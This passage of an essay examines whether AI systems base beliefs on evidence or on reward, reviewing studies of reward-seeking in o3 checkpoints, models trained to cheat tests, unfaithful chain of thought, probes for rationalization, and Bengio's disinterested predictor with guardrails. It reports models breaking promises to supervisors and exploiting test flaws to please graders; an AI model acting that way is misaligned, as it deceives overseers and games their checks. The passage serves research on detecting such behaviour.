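Suppose the feature is a compact way of building lists in Python. If the first copy uses it in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that always preferred the compact style would use it equally often in both copies, so its gap would be zero. A model that followed the users would have a negative gap.

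Højmark and colleagues also calculate the gap in log-odds, because a rate already near 0 or 100 per cent has little room to move. A rise from 98 to 99.8 per cent is less than 2 percentage points, but it multiplies the odds by about ten.

#### Honesty in early and late checkpoints

They applied the method to checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which are copies saved at different stages of training. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to make the model more capable and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

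In the main honesty task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, although it needed the tool to finish its work. One copy had learned that graders reward finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise, in about 300 trials per condition.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
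|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Changing the grader's supposed preference multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and by nearly 70 in the late one. The late checkpoint's written reasoning often made the choice explicit.

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents as it did after learning about a ruthless grader, so we shouldn't conclude that learning about the ruthless grader made it dishonest. Its behaviour changed when it learned that graders reward honesty. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made both copies more honest. Such an effect should largely cancel out of the gap between the copies, but it makes each copy's own rate hard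 to interpret.

A summary of the study, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues' *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports the same pattern in a second task, where refusing to falsify regulatory reports has bad consequences for the model. The gap was small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap on three neutral matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks, also tended to grow during training. This gap changed relatively little when the documents put two other authorities in conflict, so the models had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

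#### Checking the measure

Højmark and colleagues tested the measure on models whose dispositions they knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap favoured the authority each model had been trained to please.

They also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat for reward, for example by exploiting flaws in tests of their code. The average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version trained to cheat. The gap changed far less in a second model, Kimi K2.5, which Redwood had already judged to have learned cheating less thoroughly. These checks all used coding style, so they support the honesty results only indirectly.

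The study measures what models do rather than how confident they are. A model that breaks a promise to earn reward may have no false beliefs, just as the patient could tell her family that the lump is benign while her credence stayed at 0.2. Evidentialists accept that rewards can be reasons for *action*, even if they condemn this one. The late checkpoint's conduct shows that it gave great weight to the grader's approval, but not that approval influenced its view of the facts.

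### The reasons a model gives

Asking a model why it gave an answer, or reading its chain of thought (the text that many models write before answering), is simpler but often unreliable. In Højmark and colleagues' tests of reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and took final actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. At least 7 per cent of transcripts must therefore have included such an action without mentioning a grader.

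Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, found a similar mismatch in ordinary choices. They asked models to choose between two options, such as drugs that differed in efficacy, safety, durability and how reliably patients take them. Neither option was better in every respect. They used a model's earlier choices to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute, then calculated which attribute contributed most to its choice in a new case.

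These weights predicted 80.4 per cent of the models' new choices, but the attribute the models named as most important had the largest calculated contribution only 61.0 per cent of the time. They almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of a label's border, so their answers weren't arbitrary. The calculated contributions are estimates, and some disagreements may be close calls between two attributes.

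#### Reasoning towards a conclusion

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied motivated reasoning, in which someone starts with a conclusion and looks for ways to support it. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning to recommend safe options over gambles, then gave it written principles that favoured taking risks. As training went on, the model followed the principles less often, and its chain of thought increasingly misrepresented them to support the safe option. The same thing happened in reverse when they trained the model to prefer gambles and gave it cautious principles. In both cases, the model's conclusion depended on the earlier rewards, and its chain of thought contained arguments for that conclusion.

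Howe and Carroll used another model to rate how motivated the reasoning was on a scale from 1 to 5. One of them also rated 50 samples by hand, and the two sets of scores matched exactly in 27 cases and were within a point in 46. The prompts for these tests asked the model being tested for its view of the correct answer before it went through the principles, which may have encouraged it to rationalise. A more neutral prompt usually produced the same trend, though less smoothly.

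Motivated reasoning can be faithful, in the sense of accurately reporting how the model reached its answer. If the patient spends an hour thinking of reasons to distrust the laboratory, she may describe every step correctly and still leave out why she went looking for those reasons. Motivated reasoning also doesn't require any thought of reward. Howe and Carroll's models got their preferences from rewards, but the experiment doesn't show that the models had beliefs about a grader.

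#### Looking inside the model

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as "An expert indicates the answer is A". They classed a model's answer as motivated if it chose A only with the hint, aligned if it chose A both times, and resistant if it kept to a different answer. A reader who sees only the hinted reply may be unable to tell a motivated answer from an aligned one, because both give A and neither has to mention the hint.

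Mirtaheri and Belkin excluded answers whose chain of thought mentioned the hint, then trained probes, which are programs that make predictions from a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Before the model had written a word, a probe scored a motivated case higher than one that was not motivated 65 to 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Probes used at the end of the reasoning distinguished motivated from aligned answers better than GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, did after reading the whole chain of thought.

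In one model, a probe could identify the hinted option with 99 per cent accuracy at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell almost to chance in the middle and rose to 95 per cent near the end, even though the text never mentioned the hint. But probes could often identify the hinted option when the model did not follow the hint, so a successful probe doesn't show that the answer depends on the hint. Comparing the model's answers to the question with and without the hint shows whether it does.

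An expert's opinion is evidence, so a model that changes its answer because of one may be responding to a reason of the right kind. The experiment therefore distinguishes the reasons a model states from the reasons that change its answer, but it does not show whether the model is responding to evidence or to reward. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a disagreement about whether the written reasoning steps matter at all. In one study it reports, removing half of the steps barely affected models' answers to mathematics questions. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI maintains that OpenAI's newer models reason as a human would.

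### Does confidence change with the evidence?

A model might update badly even if reward doesn't influence it. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o against three requirements: confidence should rise with supporting evidence, fall with opposing evidence and stay the same with irrelevant evidence. On trivia questions, GPT-4o's average stated confidence was 0.915 without evidence. It rose to 0.933 with a supporting passage and fell to 0.866 with a conflicting one, as it should, but it also fell to 0.878 with an irrelevant one.

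Both models are now old, and the test measured confidence in whatever answer the model gave, even though that answer could change when the model read a new passage. A better test follows the probability of one fixed claim. *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* does this in the game Twenty Questions by tracking the probability a model gives to the true answer after each turn. Qwen3 models struggled to update even when the quality of their questions was not the cause, but further training taught them to update coherently.

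Results from 2026 are more favourable to capable models but don't show that they conditionalize in general. GPT-5.5 came close to the correct probabilities on some of Sun and colleagues' tables, once the researchers allowed for a different reasonable reading of the data. Smolin and Wilder found that estimates can change without new evidence. They had two models reason about the same case five times and sampled several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them.

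Some movement of this kind is reasonable, since people also change their minds when they notice what their evidence implies. But if different lines of reasoning from the same facts regularly produce different final numbers, those numbers depend on the line of reasoning as well as the evidence. A tester who compared one answer before a biopsy result with one answer after it could mistake this variation for updating.

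### What a test of updating would have to vary

Højmark and colleagues varied what models believed about reward, and Kim and colleagues varied the evidence. A test of whether reward affects updating would have to vary both. In log-odds, conditionalization is simple addition. Let *L* be the probability of a result if the lump is benign divided by its probability if the lump is malignant, which is 1/4 for the patient's result. The log-odds of the posterior are then the log-odds of the prior plus log *L*. A tester could fit a system's stated probabilities to

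log-odds of the answer = *a* × log-odds of the prior + *b* × log *L* + *g* × *R*

where *R* is 1 if the system believes that its grader rewards "benign", −1 if it believes that the grader rewards "malignant", and 0 if it believes that the grader rewards accuracy. A system that conditionalizes and ignores reward has *a* = *b* = 1 and *g* = 0. The table shows an invented system for which *a* and *b* are 1 but *g* is log 2, so that the supposed reward doubles or halves the odds. It starts with a prior of 0.5.

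| Evidence | Grader rewards "malignant" | Grader rewards accuracy | Grader rewards "benign" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter asking the patient to confirm her address | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| One result pointing to malignancy | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Two results pointing to malignancy | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| One clear result | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The system looks like a perfect Bayesian in the middle column. In the right-hand column, every answer is too optimistic, but each result still changes the odds by the right factor. Reward could also affect *b*, for instance if the system gave full weight to good news and half weight to bad news whenever it expected a reward for reassurance. The tester would need favourable and unfavourable results of several strengths under each belief about the grader to detect this.

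The prior has to vary as well. With a prior of 0.5, a system that ignored the prior would still give the right answer, 0.2, after an unfavourable result. If 90 per cent of such lumps were benign, the right answer would be about 0.69, and 0.2 would be clearly wrong.

Belief transfer is a greater danger here than in tests of coding style. A system that learns that graders reward "benign" might reasonably infer that most lumps are benign, and its answer would then change in response to evidence rather than reward. To prevent this, the documents would have to state how common benign lumps are and explain that the grader rewards "benign" whatever the diagnosis.

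The tester would also need to find out whether reward had changed the system's estimate or only its report. Suppose an operation does 4.5 units of harm and leaving a malignant lump does 6. At a credence of 0.2 that the lump is benign, leaving it has an expected harm of 4.8, so the system should recommend the operation. At 1/3, the expected harm is 4, so it should recommend leaving the lump. A system that reports 1/3 but recommends the operation has probably kept its estimate at 0.2 and changed only its report. This test works only if the system doesn't expect a reward for the recommendation too, so the tester would also have to vary which outputs the system believes the grader will see.

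## Should a system be trained to update on evidence alone?

A developer who wants a system to believe things "for reasons rather than rewards" could mean that the training process should use no reward, or that the finished system should respond to evidence, however it was trained. A developer can achieve either aim without the other. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and the scientific director of the non-profit LawZero, stresses the training process when he tells 80,000 Hours that his proposed predictor "is not trained by reinforcement learning".

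Suppose half of all lumps are benign, and patients write about their lump on a forum with probability 0.4 if it is benign and 0.1 if it is malignant. Then 80 per cent of the posts will report a benign lump. A model that learns only to predict the posts will give "benign" a probability of 0.8, although nobody rewarded it for reassurance.

Reward can also produce a system that responds to evidence. A model that gets the most reward by stating accurate confidence has to use the biopsy result. If its answers then depend on the result and not on its beliefs about the grader, the model is responding to evidence, even though it learned to do so through reward.

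### Marks and diagnoses

Someone might object that a disposition shaped by reward can't be a response to reasons. If a model outputs "malignant" after such results because that output was rewarded, then the reward rather than the result seems to cause the output.

Human learning suggests that rewards can shape how someone forms beliefs without being the reason for those beliefs, a distinction missing from the objection. A trainee pathologist gets marks for correct diagnoses and loses them for mistakes. Years later, she looks at a slide and concludes that a lump is malignant. The marks help explain why she can recognise the pattern, but her reason for the diagnosis is what she sees on the slide.

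How she was trained still matters. If grateful patients had awarded the marks, she would have learned to see lumps as benign whether or not they were, and anyone who found this out should trust her less, however sincere she was. A trainee might also learn to please the examiner instead of learning to read slides, and as long as the examiner was accurate, nobody could tell from her marks. Language models can learn something similar. The late o3 checkpoint kept or broke its promises largely according to what it thought graders wanted. So reward-based training doesn't prevent a system from responding to reasons, but the system could learn to please its grader instead.

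### The disinterested predictor

The most detailed proposal for avoiding this comes from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their predictor *Q* takes a statement *y* and a context *x* and returns a probability. Developers choose a broad prior over causal models of the world, with more weight on simpler models, and a fixed dataset. Conditioning the prior on the data gives a posterior *P*, and training minimises an objective *J* with the property that

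*J*(*Q*) = 0 if and only if *Q*(*y* | *x*) = *P*(*y* | *x*) for every query

and *J* is positive otherwise. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior's answers honest because only the prior, the class of models and the data determine them. An honest answer in this sense can be wrong.

Nobody can calculate a posterior over everything, so training can't compare each answer with the correct one. Bengio and colleagues say that training should instead work by removing inconsistencies. Suppose the predictor gives a benign lump a probability of 0.5, the patient's test result 0.5, the result given a benign lump 0.2, and a benign lump given the result 0.3. The probability of both the benign lump and the result is then 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 if we start from the probability of the result, but 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 if we start from the probability of a benign lump. Training can reduce this gap without anyone knowing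 the diagnosis, but data are needed to determine which of the four numbers is wrong.

#### Claims and facts

Before training, a process called contextualization sorts the data into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a "communication act", a record of what a source claimed and when. For example, "The lump was benign" becomes "a forum user wrote in May that her lump was benign", which is true even if she was mistaken.

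Whether her lump really was benign is then a hidden variable with its own probability. The Explainer, a component that proposes hidden facts that could account for a record, has to include this variable. In the forum example, a predictor could learn from other data that people with benign lumps post four times as often as the others. With posting rates of 0.4 and 0.1, the 80 posts out of 100 that report benign lumps would represent 80/0.4 = 200 patients and the other 20 would represent 20/0.1 = 200, so the predictor could recover the true rate of one half. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model would learn to repeat the claim, whereas the predictor would learn more about the people who make it.

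Bengio and colleagues say what contextualization must achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it. The sorting could be difficult. A biopsy report, for example, contains both measurements and a pathologist's opinion, and the opinion should be treated as a claim whose reliability the predictor has to estimate. Bengio and colleagues also assume that hidden facts will usually explain the records better than patterns of speech do, and that a statement will mean the same thing when it describes a fact as when somebody asserts it. They want researchers to test both assumptions in any actual system.

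#### Consequence-invariance

The proposal also requires training to be consequence-invariant, which means that nothing in the objective, the updates or the choice between saved copies may favour a predictor because of the actual or expected effects of people using its answers. Rewarding an answer for a patient's thumbs-up breaks this rule because her reaction is an effect of the answer. Scoring an answer against a diagnosis already in the dataset doesn't break it, even if a developer calls the score a reward.

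Even a reward for accuracy can train a system to break the rule of updating on evidence alone. John Doe's expected Brier score was better if he despaired of recovery than if his credence matched his chance of recovering. If patients like him adopted whatever probability a system gave them, a developer who rewarded it for predicting their outcomes accurately would be training it to discourage them.

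Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version, which requires training to treat a predictor and its counterpart alike when the two differ only by a swap of possible futures. The swap must leave the past unchanged and exchange futures that the prior treats as equally likely. In their example, a counter moves left or right at each step, and the published probability of a move to the right affects which way it goes. A predictor could steer the counter to +5 by forecasting "right" whenever it was below 5 and "left" whenever it was above. Swapping left and right gives a predictor that steers to −5, so training must not favor either one. They point out that this does not prevent steering to 0, which looks the same after the swap. How closely the formal rule matches the informal one is also unresolved.

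In an earlier version, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the predictor "has no stake" in the outcomes of its predictions. In the July revision they write that it "is given no stake". The second wording is more accurate, because a training process can avoid giving a system a stake without guaranteeing that the system has none.

#### What the safety theorem assumes

Training could still arrive at a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues therefore put the predictor behind a guardrail, which withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the log-odds of some specified harm by too much. They call a predictor dangerous if, even with the guardrail, using it would raise the log-odds of that harm above a set limit, compared with never answering. They prove that

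probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar value of *J*, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The proof is only a few lines long because it assumes that *C* is finite and leaves *R* and *C* to be estimated. Neither can be computed directly in practice, but Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes, and that *C* is small because training contains no signal that points towards harm. They illustrate the point about *R* with a chatbot that could harm 100 users through 100 critical replies to each. If the guardrail had an independent chance of 0.01 of wrongly approving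 each reply, the chance of approving all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They warn that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The mistakes could be linked, because a predictor with one false general belief, such as that reassurance never hurts anyone, could make all 10,000 of them.

The argument also depends on the prior and the data being neutral, and on the posterior itself being safe behind the guardrail. It doesn't cover misuse, attacks on the system, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, agents built around the predictor, or interactions between several predictors. Bengio and colleagues don't claim to have fully solved the problem of beliefs that a network holds but never expresses in words. They also measure harm by the posterior, so the theorem doesn't protect against a hazard if the data contain no sign of it.

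### Difficulties in practice

#### Finding the right posterior

Researchers can check a system against an exact posterior only in small artificial worlds. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) tests small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on four such tasks. In one, the network is given pairs from a hidden one-to-one matching of symbols and has to predict the next pair. If there are four symbols and two pairs have been revealed, each of the two remaining answers has a probability of 1/2. Every test uses a new matching, so the network can't memorise the answers.

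The main measure there is whether the network is as uncertain as the exact posterior, but a network can match that uncertainty without having the right probabilities. For example, a patient with a credence of 0.2 that her lump is benign is exactly as uncertain as one with a credence of 0.8. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) extends the method to tasks in which a network has to infer which class of model generated its data, and compares the network's implicit posterior with the exact one. These experiments show what networks can learn when someone has written down all the possibilities and their probabilities, which nobody can do for a predictor of the real world.

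Developers must also choose the prior. If they chose an optimistic one because users liked the results, a predictor could match the resulting posterior exactly (*J* = 0) and still be too optimistic about the patient's lump. Training towards a posterior prevents comfort from influencing the updates, but comfort can still influence the prior unless the prior is neutral. Bengio and colleagues require neutrality for this reason, but they don't prove that any particular prior is neutral.

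#### Learning without acting

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum critique of LawZero's earlier proposal, argues that nobody can find the correct causal model by observation alone. If patients who have operations live longer, the operations may help, or surgeons may choose healthier patients. A predictor could learn which explanation is right from records of past randomised trials, and Bengio and colleagues expect the dataset to include medical studies. But if nobody has run the trial that would settle a question, the predictor can only report its uncertainty.

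The same critique points out that an honest answer can be dangerous. If asked how to cure cancer, the predictor might describe a plan that includes building a powerful agent. A guardrail could withhold the plan, but only if the predictor detects the danger.

A predictor can also become an agent with very little change. In a forum discussion of LawZero's 2025 paper, *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, one participant observes that a system that classifies chess moves by quality becomes a chess player as soon as someone treats its outputs as moves. Bengio and colleagues can reply that the goal is then in the surrounding program, where people can inspect it. That is reasonable, but it makes the whole system's safety depend on that program. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, Bengio now believes that the predictor can become a capable agent without losing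 its safety guarantees, while critics doubt that the approach is technically solid or will arrive in time.

#### Predictions that alter outcomes

Suppose a clinic's system publishes the probability that a patient will miss her next appointment, and a nurse visits every patient whose published probability is at least 0.5. A patient misses the appointment with probability 0.1 if the nurse visits and 0.8 if not.

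| Published probability | Does the nurse visit? | Resulting chance of missing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | No | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.49 | No | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | Yes | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | Yes | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Bengio and colleagues want a published figure *q* to satisfy

*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(publish *q*))

where "do" means that someone sets the figure rather than merely observing it. The predictor should still stand by the figure after taking account of the effects of publishing it. In the clinic's case no figure qualifies. They suggest that the surrounding program could then choose a figure with roughly the smallest gap, which here would be just under 0.5. The nurse would stay at the clinic, and the patient would probably miss her appointment.

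The predictor can correctly give the chance as 0.8 without a visit and 0.1 with one, so it has made no mistake. The problem comes from publishing only one number, and the clinic would do better to receive both. Fornasiere and colleagues recommend training on hypothetical questions like these, though they consider getting accurate answers an open problem.

Sometimes more than one forecast would be accurate if stated, as when a patient will recover with probability 0.9 if she hears a hopeful forecast and 0.1 if she hears a bleak one. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing without regard to consequences, for instance by picking the forecast that commits the least about the future. But 0.9 and 0.1 are equally far from even odds, so that rule may not settle which to choose. Bengio and colleagues also allow the surrounding program to choose the safer forecast by explicit criteria that people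 can audit. A practical reason can then determine what the system says, but only among forecasts that would be accurate.

### What the theories of reasons recommend

Evidentialists hold that a system shouldn't base its beliefs about a patient's lump on whether they would comfort her or win a grader's approval. Approval can still be evidence if it comes from someone who knows, such as a pathologist who approves the answer "malignant", but a frightened relative's approval doesn't make "benign" more probable.

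Training a system, however, is an action, and evidentialism is a theory of reasons for belief. So it doesn't forbid a developer from building a system with comforting, unsupported beliefs, just as it doesn't forbid the patient from visiting a hypnotist. An evidentialist who objects to such a system also needs a moral argument, perhaps Clifford's point that credulity harms other people.

A developer's reasons for giving a system a disposition therefore differ from the system's reasons for a belief. A hospital may employ accurate pathologists to save lives and avoid lawsuits, but neither aim is a pathologist's reason for thinking a particular lump is malignant. A developer might reward accuracy purely to make money, exercising what Hieronymi calls managerial control, and the system could still base its answer on the biopsy result. If the developer rewarded reassurance instead, there would be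 a practical reason to make the system believe the lump was benign, but no more evidence that it was.

Pragmatists who want to count benefits among the system's own reasons have to say whose benefits they mean. In many of their best cases the believer benefits, as when a sick man recovers because he expects to. A system that believed a patient's lump was benign would get no comfort from the belief. Reward isn't obviously good for the system either, since it is a number that a program uses to adjust weights. If benefits to other people count, the patient's calm has to be weighed against her surgeon's need for an accurate figure and her sister's wish to know her own risk. The system can tell each of them something different, but it can't hold two credences in the same claim, 0.3 for the patient's benefit and 0.2 for the surgeon's.

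Pragmatists may still favour building a system that follows the evidence, because so many people would rely on it. Suppose a system makes its answers to 1,000 patients slightly more reassuring than the evidence supports, and this gives each patient 0.1 units of comfort, or 100 in total. If one patient in 100 makes a worse decision as a result and loses 20 units, the total loss is 200. If only one in 1,000 does, the loss is 20, and the added reassurance seems worthwhile. But the comfort depends on patients not knowing that the answers are skewed. Once they learn that the system adds a fixed amount to its estimates, they can subtract it. If they learn that it answers "benign" whatever the result, they can't learn anything about their condition from the answer.

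An instrumentalist can argue in much the same way for a strict policy of following the evidence. The argument is stronger for a developer than it was for the patient, who might correctly recognise that the truth was useless to her. A developer chooses one disposition for many conversations and can't foresee which answers somebody will use. Making exceptions for useless truths would also leave users unsure whether a given answer followed the evidence.

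Evidentialists and pragmatists can therefore recommend the same training while disagreeing about why the biopsy result is a reason for the system's belief. Their recommendations are more likely to differ for a system that nobody consults for facts, such as a companion in a game.

### Stakes without changed credences

If the stakes governed what a system investigates, says and does, but not its credences, practical reasons would have a large role without being reasons for belief.

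The value of further inquiry depends on the stakes, even when the patient's current credence is the same. After her first result, her lump has a 0.8 probability of being malignant, and leaving a malignant lump would do her 6 units of harm. A second test of the same accuracy has a 0.32 chance of being clear, which would lower the probability to 0.5 and the expected harm of leaving the lump to 3. If an operation would do her 2 units of harm, she should have it whatever the second result is, so the test is worth nothing. If an operation would do her 4, she should skip it after a clear result, which would reduce her expected harm by 1 unit, so the test is worth 0.32 units.

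A disinterested predictor wouldn't itself order a test to decide between two theories. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that if both fit the past data equally well, it averages over them and has no drive to find out which is right. A person or a surrounding program must decide when uncertainty is worth reducing.

Disclosure also calls for practical judgement. The summary of a talk by Bengio, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, describes a predictor that may withhold knowledge but won't lie. But withholding has to follow the right policy. If a system always reports favourable results and withholds unfavourable ones, a patient who understands this will lower her credence that the lump is benign to 0.2 when she hears nothing, exactly as if it had told her. Asking her before the test whether she wants to know the result avoids this problem.

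A predictor that follows only the evidence does not determine whether tonight is a good time to tell the patient her diagnosis. Bengio and colleagues leave such choices to explicit rules outside the predictor. Wright and Sparks (2023) argue in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* that machines should respond to normative reasons when they adopt ends, instead of only finding efficient means to ends that people set. Their argument concerns ends rather than beliefs, so a developer could accept it and still keep the patient's distress from influencing the system's estimate of her diagnosis.

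Training can't completely separate evidence from benefit while computing power is limited. Bengio and colleagues require training to give at least a minimum weight to questions about harm. This affects where the remaining errors are likely to be, but not the posterior that the predictor is trained to approximate. Stakes can therefore influence how accurate a credence is, although they shouldn't push it toward the answer someone would prefer.

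A system that updates on evidence alone forgoes fewer benefits than a person who does the same. The patient may be unable to sleep unless *she* believes that her lump is benign, but a system affects her through what it says and does, which its developers can regulate separately from its credences. An exception might be an agent that gives up when it thinks success is unlikely, and would solve more problems if it were overconfident. But its developers could tell it to keep trying at lower odds, which would give it the same benefit with an accurate credence.
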